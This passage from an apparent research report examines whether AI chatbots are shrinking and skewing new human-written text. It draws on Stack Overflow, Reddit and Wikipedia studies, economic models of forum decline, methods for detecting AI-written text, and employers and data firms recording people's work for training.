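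They found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time users, just over a fifth among users with intermediate experience, and about 15% among experts. If beginners with easy questions had been the first to leave, posts from first-time users should have fallen the most. Perhaps they didn't because some people new to Stack Overflow are not new to programming. An experienced engineer may open an account only after a chatbot has failed. Burtch and colleagues did find a sharp fall among new users, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not resolve the disagreement.

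### Fewer hard questions too

The share of advanced questions rose, but that doesn't show how their number changed. The number can be estimated roughly by assuming that questions across the whole site have the same mix as the Python questions Han and colleagues studied.

| Difficulty | Questions a month, year to May 2022 | Questions in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40,000 | 260 |
| Intermediate | 64,000 | 1,400 |
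| Advanced | 18,000 | 2,100 |

Basic questions fell by more than 99%, but advanced ones also fell by almost 90%. The real number of advanced questions in December 2025 may be even lower, because code complexity rose more in Python than in less common languages. Stack Overflow has lost most of its text about hard tasks too, whereas in the invented example at the start of this report, the amount of text about AI-resistant tasks held steady even when people produced no text in their freed hours.

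Premise three is therefore true of Stack Overflow if it refers to the share of hard questions, but AI developers do not get a larger number of them from the site. This may be partly because AI now answers many questions that were hard for it in 2022. Most of the studies use data that end in 2023, so they describe what people asked when the alternative was an early ChatGPT. Even the study with the longest coverage ends in November 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The share of advanced questions could stay high while their number keeps falling toward zero.

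### Questions without answers

Stack Overflow contributes answers as well as questions to training. The answers show how to solve the problems, and they depend on a small group of people. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) sorted users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT. About 2% were "producers", who had posted at least ten times and mostly answered questions, and about 1% were "consumers", who had also posted at least ten times but mostly asked them.

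In the following year, producers posted fewer answers. They asked about as many questions as before, but more of them were about new and fast-growing subjects. Consumers asked fewer questions and posted more answers. Askers accepted a smaller share of consumers' answers, which had become more similar to ones that Kim and colleagues generated with GPT-3.5. AI may therefore have written some of the consumers' answers, even though they appear under a person's name.

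*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) examined all 54,637 questions posted from 2016 to 2025 on a smaller sister site for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs. Questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. Over the same period, the share that never got an answer rose from 18% to 31%, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 hours to 12.8. About 210 questions from 2025 have an answer that the asker accepted, compared with about 2,740 from 2022. Unanswered questions give a model examples of problems without solutions.

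The Ethereum data offer little evidence that questions shifted from some subjects to others, though. Abdelaziz sorted the questions into 22 topics and found that, among the eleven largest, no topic's share changed by more than about two percentage points between 2016–2022 and 2023–2025. The share of questions with an accepted answer fell by 9.40 points between the two periods, and would have fallen by 9.32 if the mix of topics had stayed the same. A shift toward topics that the site had always served badly therefore explains very little of the fall.

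The analysis doesn't measure difficulty, so questions within each topic may still have become harder. AI also can't explain the whole fall in volume. Questions on the site had already dropped from 10,392 in 2018 to 3,742 in 2020 before recovering, so interest in Ethereum probably explains a lot of the fall.

### Reddit and Wikipedia

Programming could be an extreme case, because a programmer can run a chatbot's answer and see at once whether it works. The Reddit study covers questions whose answers are harder to check. It compares 26 communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law, personal finance and health, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants. Between December 2022 and May 2023, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to those in the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. The margin of error rules out a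 fall larger than 3.4%.

The researchers also repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. This showed that posts in a third group, where people ask questions out of curiosity, had already been falling for years at about the same rate as after ChatGPT's release. The group's 18% drop after the release is therefore not clear evidence of an effect of AI.

Six months may be too short to detect a change in habits. A comparison of 2021–22 with 2024–25 shows a 24% rise in the advice communities, but by then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and started putting AI summaries in its search results, so the cause is unclear. A large fall in human-written posts does not seem to be masked by AI-written ones, since the researchers estimate that the machine-written share rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones.

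People may keep asking Reddit about disputes with landlords because they want to hear from someone who has had one. If so, the human record of everyday problems is better preserved than the record of programming. But the study counts posts without examining their content. People could have taken the simplest legal questions to chatbots and posted more complicated ones instead.

The evidence on Wikipedia is closer to the pattern on Stack Overflow. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Kim and colleagues also cite a larger fall in views and edits for articles that overlap heavily with what ChatGPT produces. This suggests some selective loss outside programming. Still, Wikipedia resembles Stack Overflow in that people mostly want a fact and don't much mind who supplies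 it.

### When losing the forum hurts everyone

Three formal models predict different outcomes for this process, largely because they are based on different assumptions about why people contribute and what AI needs from them.

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) focuses on how a forum becomes more useful when more people use it. Braess's paradox is that adding a road can make everyone's journey slower because of how drivers respond. The paper's model treats a chatbot as the added road.

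In each round, people choose between the chatbot and the forum, and tend toward whichever was more useful in the previous round. The chatbot gets less useful as its training data ages, and the company decides when to pay for retraining. In the paper's worked example, the forum's benefit to each user per round equals the share of people still using it, so it is 1 when everybody does. A newly trained chatbot gives a benefit of 3, which halves every round until the company retrains it.

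Suppose the company never retrains. Everyone starts on the chatbot and gets a benefit of 3. By the fourth round the chatbot gives only 0.375, but about 64% of people still use it, so the forum gives its remaining users just 0.36. Everyone would get 1 if they all returned to the forum together, but nobody gains by returning alone. By the seventh round, people have received less in total than if the chatbot had never existed.

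In this example, a company maximises its revenue by retraining six times in 20 rounds, and users end up better off than with the forum alone. But Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off. The company can retrain rarely and keep its customers, because the forum they would go back to is nearly empty.

The model is less informative about training data, because it assumes that retraining always restores the chatbot to full quality, no matter how few people have used the forum in the meantime. In the model, users are worse off only because they lose the forum as an alternative. If an empty forum also made retraining less effective, users would presumably be even worse off.

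### A case against the doom loop

Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, is more optimistic. Gans argues that AI is unlikely to drive away the people whose contributions it learns from, the "doom loop" that some commentators fear. In Gans's view, AI answers the easy questions and gives people more reason to answer the harder ones.

The argument starts from free-riding. Someone who could answer a question may leave it in the hope that someone else will. The highest cost at which a person still answers, ĉ, is the point where answering now is worth exactly as much as waiting:

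αV + u − (C + ĉ) = αV × δF(ĉ) / (1 − (1 − F(ĉ))δ)

The left-hand side is the benefit of answering. V is the answer's value to users in general, α is the fraction of that value the contributor cares about, and u is a personal reward such as reputation. C is the part of the cost every contributor faces, and ĉ is the part that varies. The right-hand side is the value of leaving the question to others. F(ĉ) is the chance that the next person to see the question will answer it, and δ is the weight people give to an answer that arrives one period later.

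When AI handles everything below some cost k, the chance that the next person answers falls to F(ĉ) − F(k). Waiting becomes less attractive, so people accept higher costs. With invented values of αV = 1, u = C and δ = 0.9, and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, people without AI answer when the cost is below 0.28. If AI handles everything below 0.20, people answer when the cost is between 0.20 and 0.38. Gans takes this to mean that the total range of answered questions grows, here from 0.28 to 0.38, and that the available training data grows with it.

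But this total includes the AI's own answers. In the example, the band of questions that people answer narrows from 0.28 to 0.18 and moves toward questions that take more effort. The human part shrinks whenever the threshold rises, whatever numbers are chosen, because people accept more effort only when they are less likely to be able to rely on someone else. Gans built the model to argue against the doom loop, but it predicts a skewed human record. It predicts no harm because it assumes that the AI's answers are as good as human ones, and the fourth premise concerns whether they are.

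The model also predicts that each person is less likely to answer a given question, which fits the longer waits on the Ethereum site. Gans says the optimistic result could fail if a site that depends on advertising loses too many visitors and closes, or if the personal reward u shrinks. There is some evidence that u is shrinking. On Stack Overflow, experienced users cut their answers more than their questions, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people see it.

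AI companies could pay for answers instead, but Gans finds that this works less well than one might expect, because a higher payment makes everyone more likely to answer, which again gives each person a reason to wait for someone else to do it. A profit-maximising company would therefore leave some worthwhile answers unpaid for.

### How sharply people would have to stop

The knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues is the most pessimistic of the three. In this model, good AI advice leads people to study less and so add less to general knowledge. The result depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%.

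A collapse can reinforce itself only if ε is greater than 4. This is a demanding condition, because even when ε is 4, a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third.

The threshold comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to keep knowledge up to date. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed is proportional to X². The effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2), because learning is less rewarding when there is little general knowledge to combine it with. If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of its previous level. When ε is 2, people's effort falls only to a half, so the stock can recover. When ε is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

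When ε is above 4, a large enough stock of general knowledge can survive as long as AI's advice is not too accurate. Beyond a certain accuracy, the stock disappears whatever its starting size. When ε is below 4, more accurate AI still lowers the long-run stock, but there is no such tipping point.

Nobody has measured ε, but Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary a lot, because doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, legal liability and reputations that keep them working at a problem even when a machine offers an answer. Someone who answers strangers' questions for free has much less reason to keep going, so Stack Overflow may be close to a worst case and a poor guide to how a hospital or law firm would respond. The fall in posts isn't a reliable measure of ε either, because some of the effort may have moved to private chats.

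Kallel and El Louadi also say the best test of the model is its prediction that AI's advice should eventually get worse where public knowledge has thinned out enough. Programming doesn't fit this prediction so far. Posting on Stack Overflow has nearly stopped, yet AI has become so good at writing code that Dropbox's former chief technology officer, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton, expects never to write it by hand again. The old answers are still available for training, and AI companies have other sources, including their users' private conversations. A fairer test would be AI's advice on a programming tool too new for the old answers to cover.

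## How far human and machine text can be told apart

Counts of Stack Overflow questions are evidence of a skewed human record only if people wrote the questions, and chatbots have probably written some of the site's answers. To confirm a skew, a researcher needs to know who or what wrote each text, when, and for what task. Most sources provide only part of this information, which is known as provenance. Stack Overflow gives a date and a subject but doesn't establish who or what wrote a post. A page in a web archive has no task label, and its date is when a crawler fetched it, which may be years after it was written.

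To show a skew in what people write, a study would have to count human texts by task over several years. The AI-written share of a genre isn't enough, because it can rise while people write as much as before. If people write 100 recipes a month and chatbots add 50, a third of new recipes come from machines, but the number written by people hasn't changed.

### Detectors

Statistical detectors classify a text by its wording. Some rely on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because models generate mostly likely words. Other detectors, such as the commercial product Pangram, are trained on texts known to be written by humans or machines.

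The newest general-purpose models can tell human from machine text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested them on about 36,000 documents from 24 datasets. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini wrongly flagged one.

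Ordinary web pages are harder to classify. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a free version of the Pangram detector on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They set it to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in standard tests. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text to find. It also caught only 72% of machine-written English texts in one test set and 36% of those in other languages.

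The commercial version flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages, but it is expensive to run on the whole web. At the list prices Desai and colleagues give, Pangram costs about 38 cents per document and GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, about 3 cents. An average Common Crawl release has 1.59 billion usable pages, so checking one release would cost about $600 million with Pangram and $43 million with Sol if the pages were as long as the test documents.

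Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, gives a condition for when such checks are worthwhile:

g × Δq ≥ c

Here g is how reliably the check identifies the source, Δq is how much more the human work is worth than the imitation, and c is the cost of checking. Even a perfect detector, at 3 cents a page, would pay for itself only if a human page were worth at least 3 cents more to the developer than a machine-written one. Few web pages are likely to meet that condition, so developers have a reason to use cheaper detectors that make more mistakes.

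There is also a theoretical limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that even the best possible detector gets worse as machine text becomes statistically closer to human text:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Total variation (TV) distance measures how far apart the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV distance of 0.5 the best possible AUROC is 0.875, and at 0.1 it is 0.595.

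So far, detection has improved. On a fixed sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. But these tests mostly cover text that nobody had tried to disguise. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts after software rewrote them to avoid detection. A low flag rate is therefore weak evidence of human authorship wherever writers have a reason to hide their use of AI.

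### Counting words across many texts

Researchers can also estimate the AI-written share of a whole collection without judging any single text. They compare how often certain words appear with how often people and models normally use them:

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × machine rate

Here α is the AI-written share. If a word appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of machine-written ones and 3% of this year's, then α is 20%. In practice, researchers use many words together.

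The method can mistake a genre's normal style for AI use. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied it to computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. It put the AI-written share at 13.1% for review papers, which summarise other research, and 1.9% for the rest. Without a correction, this gap would look like evidence that AI use had spread faster in review papers. They corrected later estimates for these errors. If the method finds every AI-written paper, an estimate of 30% for review papers becomes (30 − 13.1) / (100 − 13.1), or about 19%.

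Word lists also go out of date. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tracked 27 words and phrases that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The frequency of these terms more than doubled from early 2023 to late 2025, then fell by about 8% in early 2026, although a detector was flagging more pages than ever as AI-written. Newer models may use these terms less, or writers may have learned to delete them. People also pick up the models' vocabulary, even in speech, so their writing can't be distinguished from a chatbot's by counting words.

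### Watermarks, declarations and dates

A company can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. In a 200-word text by a person, about 100 words would come from the favoured groups. Fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would have 130 or more, so a count that high is strong evidence of a watermark. The method works only on models whose makers use it, and heavy rewriting can remove the signal, so the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

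Signed metadata is a tamper-evident record attached to a file, showing which software made and edited it. It works better for photographs than for prose, because copying and pasting text removes the record. Even an intact record may show only that someone typed the words, and they may have been copying them from a chatbot on another screen.

Disclosure depends on people admitting that they used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from paid online workers. Of these, 44 had seen answers that a model appeared to have written, but only nine of the 44 said that workers had volunteered that they used one.

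The date of collection is the most dependable evidence, since people wrote almost everything that archives collected before 2022. But it can't help with new text, and the argument for a skew is about new human text. Dates mentioned in a text are less dependable. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was too old to be AI-written because it mentioned an early date. Desai and colleagues found that when it made this argument about machine-written prose based on a person's ideas, it was right only 35% of the time, compared with its usual 80%. The dates may not have caused these mistakes, though, because changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered no more verdicts than rerunning the test on the same documents.

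### How much of the web machines write

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Bestvater and colleagues, at the Pew Research Center, ran the same free detector on English-language pages from the same archive and flagged only 10% in July 2026.

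The gap is even wider for English-only pages, where Visokay and colleagues' figure is 32.8%. They correct for AI text that the detector misses, while Pew only counts flagged pages. Pew also seems to have used a stricter setting, since it flagged about 1% of pages from 2021. For both studies to be right, that setting would have to catch only about 28% of English pages with AI text, which is possible, but neither study tested it. The range Visokay and colleagues give for their main estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, is much too narrow to reflect this uncertainty. Their estimate also depends mostly on one detector, because the second did barely better than guessing on web pages.

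The studies do agree on which kinds of site have the most AI text.

| Type of site | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, English, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Visokay and colleagues also found less AI text on the sites that other important sites link to most (11.6%) than on the least connected ones (27.5%). The two least connected groups account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since late 2021. They include the sites of a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor. Describing a small business is an ordinary task, so this is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing people at ordinary writing. But the salon owner might never have written the page without AI, in which case no human text was lost.

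These figures cover old pages as well as new ones. Bestvater and colleagues flagged over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a study that ran a commercial version of Pangram on 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive. It found that about 35% of new English-language websites were at least partly AI-generated by mid-2025.

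### News, science, Wikipedia and code

Other genres vary at least as much. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local papers. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) found AI-written passages in only 0.3% of 32,516 reports by financial analysts, though the reports date from 2023 and 2024.

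Science offers the clearest comparison between kinds of writing. Elazar and Antoniak studied the titles and abstracts of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. Pangram flagged 43.3% of computer science review papers in 2025, up from 7.4% in 2023. For other papers the figure rose from 2.7% to 23.3%. The corrected word counts show a smaller gap in 2025, with 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers. Summarising earlier work is closer to what AI does well than running a new experiment, so the difference is in the direction we would expect from a skew. But other papers are so much more common that they still include nearly six times as many AI-written papers as reviews do.

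Karr and colleagues found differences between subjects too. Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. It flagged none from 2013 to 2015 in any of the four fields they studied, so theologians' usual style probably doesn't explain the difference. However, the samples have fewer than 100 abstracts per field, and a flag is little evidence of who did the thinking behind the paper.

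The best-known figures for Wikipedia and public code are older. Two detectors set to flag 1% of older articles flagged over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024). Daniotti and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to estimate that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions American programmers added to GitHub in late 2024. That share has almost certainly risen since. Neither figure shows whether people have shifted from writing simple articles or functions to writing harder ones.

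### Filters and blocked crawlers

Filtering alone can change the mix of human text in a developer's training data. If a developer removed every page with AI text from Common Crawl with perfect accuracy, 70.5% of .com pages and 94.2% of .gov pages would remain, according to Visokay and colleagues' estimates. Government text would gain about a third in weight relative to commercial text, even if people had written as much of each as before.

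Websites can also block the crawlers that collect training data. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 paper from the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains, including their robots.txt files, which tell crawlers what they may collect. Within a year, site owners had fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training set, and about 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. The Initiative, whose researchers trace where training data comes from, had audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, recording their sources, creators, dates and licences. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed, and the listed licences were often wrong.

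These restrictions can make it seem that what people write has changed. If a newspaper blocks crawlers, its reporters may file as many stories as before, but new web crawls won't contain them. A researcher comparing crawls from before and after the block would see less everyday news and might wrongly conclude that AI had replaced the reporters. Only companies that pay for a license can still get the text. Missing text also affects estimates of the AI-written share, because Common Crawl misses most of the large social media platforms.

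Public web pages don't show everything people use AI for. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, note that AI summaries of recorded conversations often stay private, while AI-written journalism can end up in training data. A survey of public pages would therefore miss the loss of meeting notes written by people.

### A report by a person and a model

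Suppose a building surveyor dictates that a roof leaks beside the chimney, two gutters have cracked and the back bedroom is damp. A chatbot turns this into a 400-word report. The surveyor changes the recommendation from a new roof to a repair, corrects one other line and sends the report to the client.

The dictation and the two corrections came from the surveyor. The model wrote the rest, although it contains facts that only the surveyor knew. Leaving the other lines unchanged was also a human judgement if the surveyor read them carefully, but no one can tell from the report whether that happened. A developer who gets only the finished report doesn't have the dictation and can't see which lines the surveyor changed.

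When AI writes up a surveyor's findings, a model learning about leaking roofs loses little because the facts are still there, but a model learning how surveyors write gets almost nothing useful. A filter that removes AI-written text would discard the facts along with the wording. In principle, a developer could treat the two separately. Desai and colleagues found that when people supplied the ideas and a model supplied the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas 99% of the time and the source of the prose 81% of the time.

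Most detectors give each text one verdict, which depends on the share of machine writing someone chooses as the cutoff. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded every edit as 99 people wrote 362 texts, most of them with a model's help. On average, models wrote about half of the words, and authorship switched between person and model 23 times per text. Dycke and colleagues counted a text as AI-written if a model had produced at least half of it. By that rule, Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5% of the human texts and GPTZero, another commercial detector, 11.5%. Most of the free detectors flagged nearly all the human texts. Some of these errors come from the rule, which counts a text that is 45% machine-written as human.

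Light editing by a model can also trigger detectors. When Karr and colleagues had a model polish the prose of published abstracts, the two commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period. Detectors can also miss machine text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram rated an article 93% human even though it openly quotes long passages from ChatGPT. In related trials, some sentences changed category when only the text around them changed. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero classified 19 of 105 articles differently.

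Adding a "mixed" category doesn't solve the problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged very few of them when only its "AI" label counted, but about ten times as many when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts also counted. How much human writing a study finds in a collection can therefore depend on how it treats joint work, which may now be the most common kind of writing.

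### When models influence what people write

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that even if every text had a reliable label, this wouldn't be enough, because people act partly on models' advice and the next models learn from those actions. Developers can keep old text, remove machine text and pay for new human work, but none of this makes people's behaviour independent of the models again.

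The surveyor might write the next report unaided but follow a structure learned from a hundred chatbot drafts and recommend a repair that a chatbot suggested last month. A label saying a person wrote it would be correct, but detecting the model's influence would mean judging where the ideas came from. Models vary widely at this. In Desai and colleagues' tests, when people wrote up a model's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a model's in 98% of cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

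Some evidence suggests that this influence is real. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research showing that words that models use especially often have spread to podcasts, and experiments in which AI help made individual stories better but more alike. They acknowledge that most studies of how people rely on AI for decisions measure intentions or self-reported use, so nobody knows how often people actually adopt its advice without checking it.

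People have never been independent of their media, so there was never a human record free of outside influence. Surveyors, for example, learned from textbooks written by people who had learned from other textbooks. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also compare AI with print, but argue that AI's influence is faster, larger and harder to see. Models learned a great deal from text by people who had all read the same books, so training can't require writers to be free of outside influence.

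But the reply doesn't show that the amount of influence is harmless. Whether people start to make the same mistakes matters more than how fast an idea spreads, since a good idea that spreads quickly is useful. If a popular textbook gives bad advice about damp, other textbooks may contradict it, and a researcher can trace the error to a published page. If one widely used chatbot gives the same advice in private, thousands of surveyors may repeat it in reports that look like independent confirmation. The next model could then learn the error from text that people wrote.

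How much chatbots make people's work alike depends on how many different models people use, how much those models disagree and how often people check the answers. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same task to people who use chatbots heavily and people who rarely do, then comparing how varied each group's work is and how often its members make the same errors. If the influence is strong, it should be strongest on ordinary tasks, because people have most reason to give those to a chatbot. New human text about these tasks would then be less independent as well as scarcer. A surveyor who measures the damp in a building and finds that the chatbot was wrong still adds new information, even if the report sounds like a chatbot wrote it.

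## Everyday and expert work recorded for training

An employer that recorded the surveyor at work would have the dictation, the chatbot's draft and the two corrections, all of which the finished report leaves out. It would also know who did what, when and for which job, so nobody would need a detector. AI developers have begun to make or buy such recordings. They also hire people to do tasks specifically for training, and they hold their own users' conversations. If these sources covered the tasks that people stop writing about, the fourth premise would fail. Whether they do depends on how developers choose which tasks to record.

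### Clicks and keystrokes at Meta

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers that logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional snapshots of the screen. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta wanted the data to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes the internal announcement of the program, called the Model Capability Initiative. Meta explained that models were good at research and coding but lacked "some of the basic ways that humans use computers", such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

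Meta's models did badly at using dropdown menus, which nearly every office worker can do. The web has plenty of instructions for filling in an expense form but hardly any records of someone moving a cursor through one, because people had little reason to make them. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that the lack of such data was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities developers wanted, and that developers would have to produce it themselves.

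Software like this records the menus employees use and also the text they write, such as answers to complaints, whether or not AI could have written it. Recording work as people do it is therefore less selective than paying for examples of what models get wrong, which makes it one of the better candidates for replacing lost text about ordinary tasks.

Recording can only capture work that people still do. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in a memo that agents would eventually do most of the work, with people guiding and checking them, according to Platformer. A complete recording of an employee's day would then consist mostly of directing and reviewing. This has already started, since the data Meta collected included employees' full AI prompts, as Landymore reported in *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up*. If a company starts recording its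 bookkeepers after a chatbot has taken over payment reminders, it will get no examples of reminders written by people.

The programme also ran for only about two months. At first Meta gave employees no way to opt out, although it excluded Europe because of privacy law. In the week the news broke, Meta also confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the tracking, some because they feared the data would help replace them. Meta paused the programme on 22 June 2026 after learning that anyone at the company could read sensitive data it had collected, including private conversations and performance data, as The Next Web reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026).

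The program was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard. Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. Meta has not said whether it ever trained a model on the data.

An optional programme would be easier to defend but would record a narrower range of work. Before the suspension, employees could already switch the tracking off for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. If people use such a button as intended, the recordings will lack conversations about pay, illness and dismissal. These are common in offices, and a model would benefit from seeing how a considerate person handles them. The range of work also depends on which companies are recorded. Mark Zuckerberg defended the programme internally by arguing that models learn best when they "watch very smart people work", according to Ynetnews' *Meta’s AI employee surveillance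 backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data*. Few companies with that aim would start by recording an ordinary office, such as a small letting agency.

### Chores and factory work on film

Robots have created a much larger demand for recordings of everyday work. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, for $90 a month. In October 2026 a reporter found her wearing a head-mounted camera for the third time, but nobody had told her that the footage would train robots to do her job. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) reports that managers told tailors near Delhi the cameras would show clients the quality of their work. The tailors suspected that the real reason was AI, so they opened the cameras and watched the footage on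 their phones.

Other people film themselves for money. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), an AFP story carried by Geo News, describes a housewife who earned just over two dollars for an hour of video of chores such as slicing mangoes. Kirubakaran earns even less, about 40 cents an hour, if she works the nine-hour days she describes, six days a week.

The companies that collect this footage look for variety. Instawork, a staffing company, recorded market vendors in Bengaluru. One of its employees told Newslaundry that he starts by finding places and occupations with diverse day-to-day activities (*Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, 2026). At Objectways, a data company in Karur, a woman chops onions in a mock kitchen. The company also pays Americans to film their housework, partly because American plates are often ceramic,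 and a robot that has learned to grip the steel plates common in India might crush them.

Robots that learn by imitation benefit from varied training data. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that the robots' ability to cope with new settings follows a power law in the number of environments and objects they have trained on, whereas more demonstrations in the same environment soon stop helping. A first video of a new kitchen is therefore much more useful than a thousandth video of a familiar one, even if both show someone making the same coffee. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that customers of Memories.ai, which sells first-person video, increasingly ask for a wider range of workplaces, tasks and camera angles.

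The volumes are growing fast. All but the last row of this table come from the comparison of datasets by Amirian and colleagues.

| Collection | Hours | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Robots that people operate by hand |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | Daily life |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | Skilled work in 30 categories |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Manual labour |
| Memories.ai, first month of testing | over 1,000,000 | Paid recording tasks |

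The Memories.ai figure comes from the company itself, and a month of raw footage isn't comparable with a finished dataset. The company aims to collect more than 10 million hours by March 2027. At two dollars an hour, paying the people who film would cost about $20 million, a small sum for a large AI developer. Cost is unlikely to stop buyers from filling the gap for physical tasks that cameras can capture.

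HubEgo-100K includes video of plumbing, which otherwise leaves only an invoice as a record. Its 12,227 contributors strapped phones to their heads and filmed their own unscripted work, which also included bricklaying, hairdressing and engine repair. No contributor accounts for more than 0.22% of the hours, and half recorded about 21 minutes or less. No public record of manual work on this scale existed when developers trained language models on the web, so in this case automation has led people to record more of an activity than before.

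The recordings are still selective. Hub Labs, the company behind the dataset, used AI models to keep the parts in which the contributor's hands perform the named task, and at least one hand appears in 95% of the sampled frames. To protect privacy, it cut passages that show other people's faces or readable documents and screens. This filtering removes much of what a plumber does apart from fixing pipes, such as explaining to a customer why the cheap repair won't last, and video can't record what the plumber feels through the wrench.

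Footage of this kind mainly helps teach machines to move. It does little to replace the reminders and how-to answers that people no longer write, which is the shortage the argument describes. It is relevant because it shows that buyers will pay for recordings of everyday tasks when models do them badly. This suggests that they will stop paying for footage of towel folding once robots can fold towels. After that, new footage will come only from people who still fold towels and have some other reason to film it.

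### Professionals who write tasks and answers

Developers also pay professionals to invent tasks, write example answers and draw up rubrics. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models of deals such as stock market flotations. That is roughly 70 times what the housewife in the AFP story earned. A developer paying that much will want tasks that its model can't yet do.

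Demand for people without special expertise has fallen, at least at some companies. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 generalist annotators, who labelled and rated material on all kinds of subjects, and announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Writing the bear story for InstructGPT in 2022 would have been a generalist's job.

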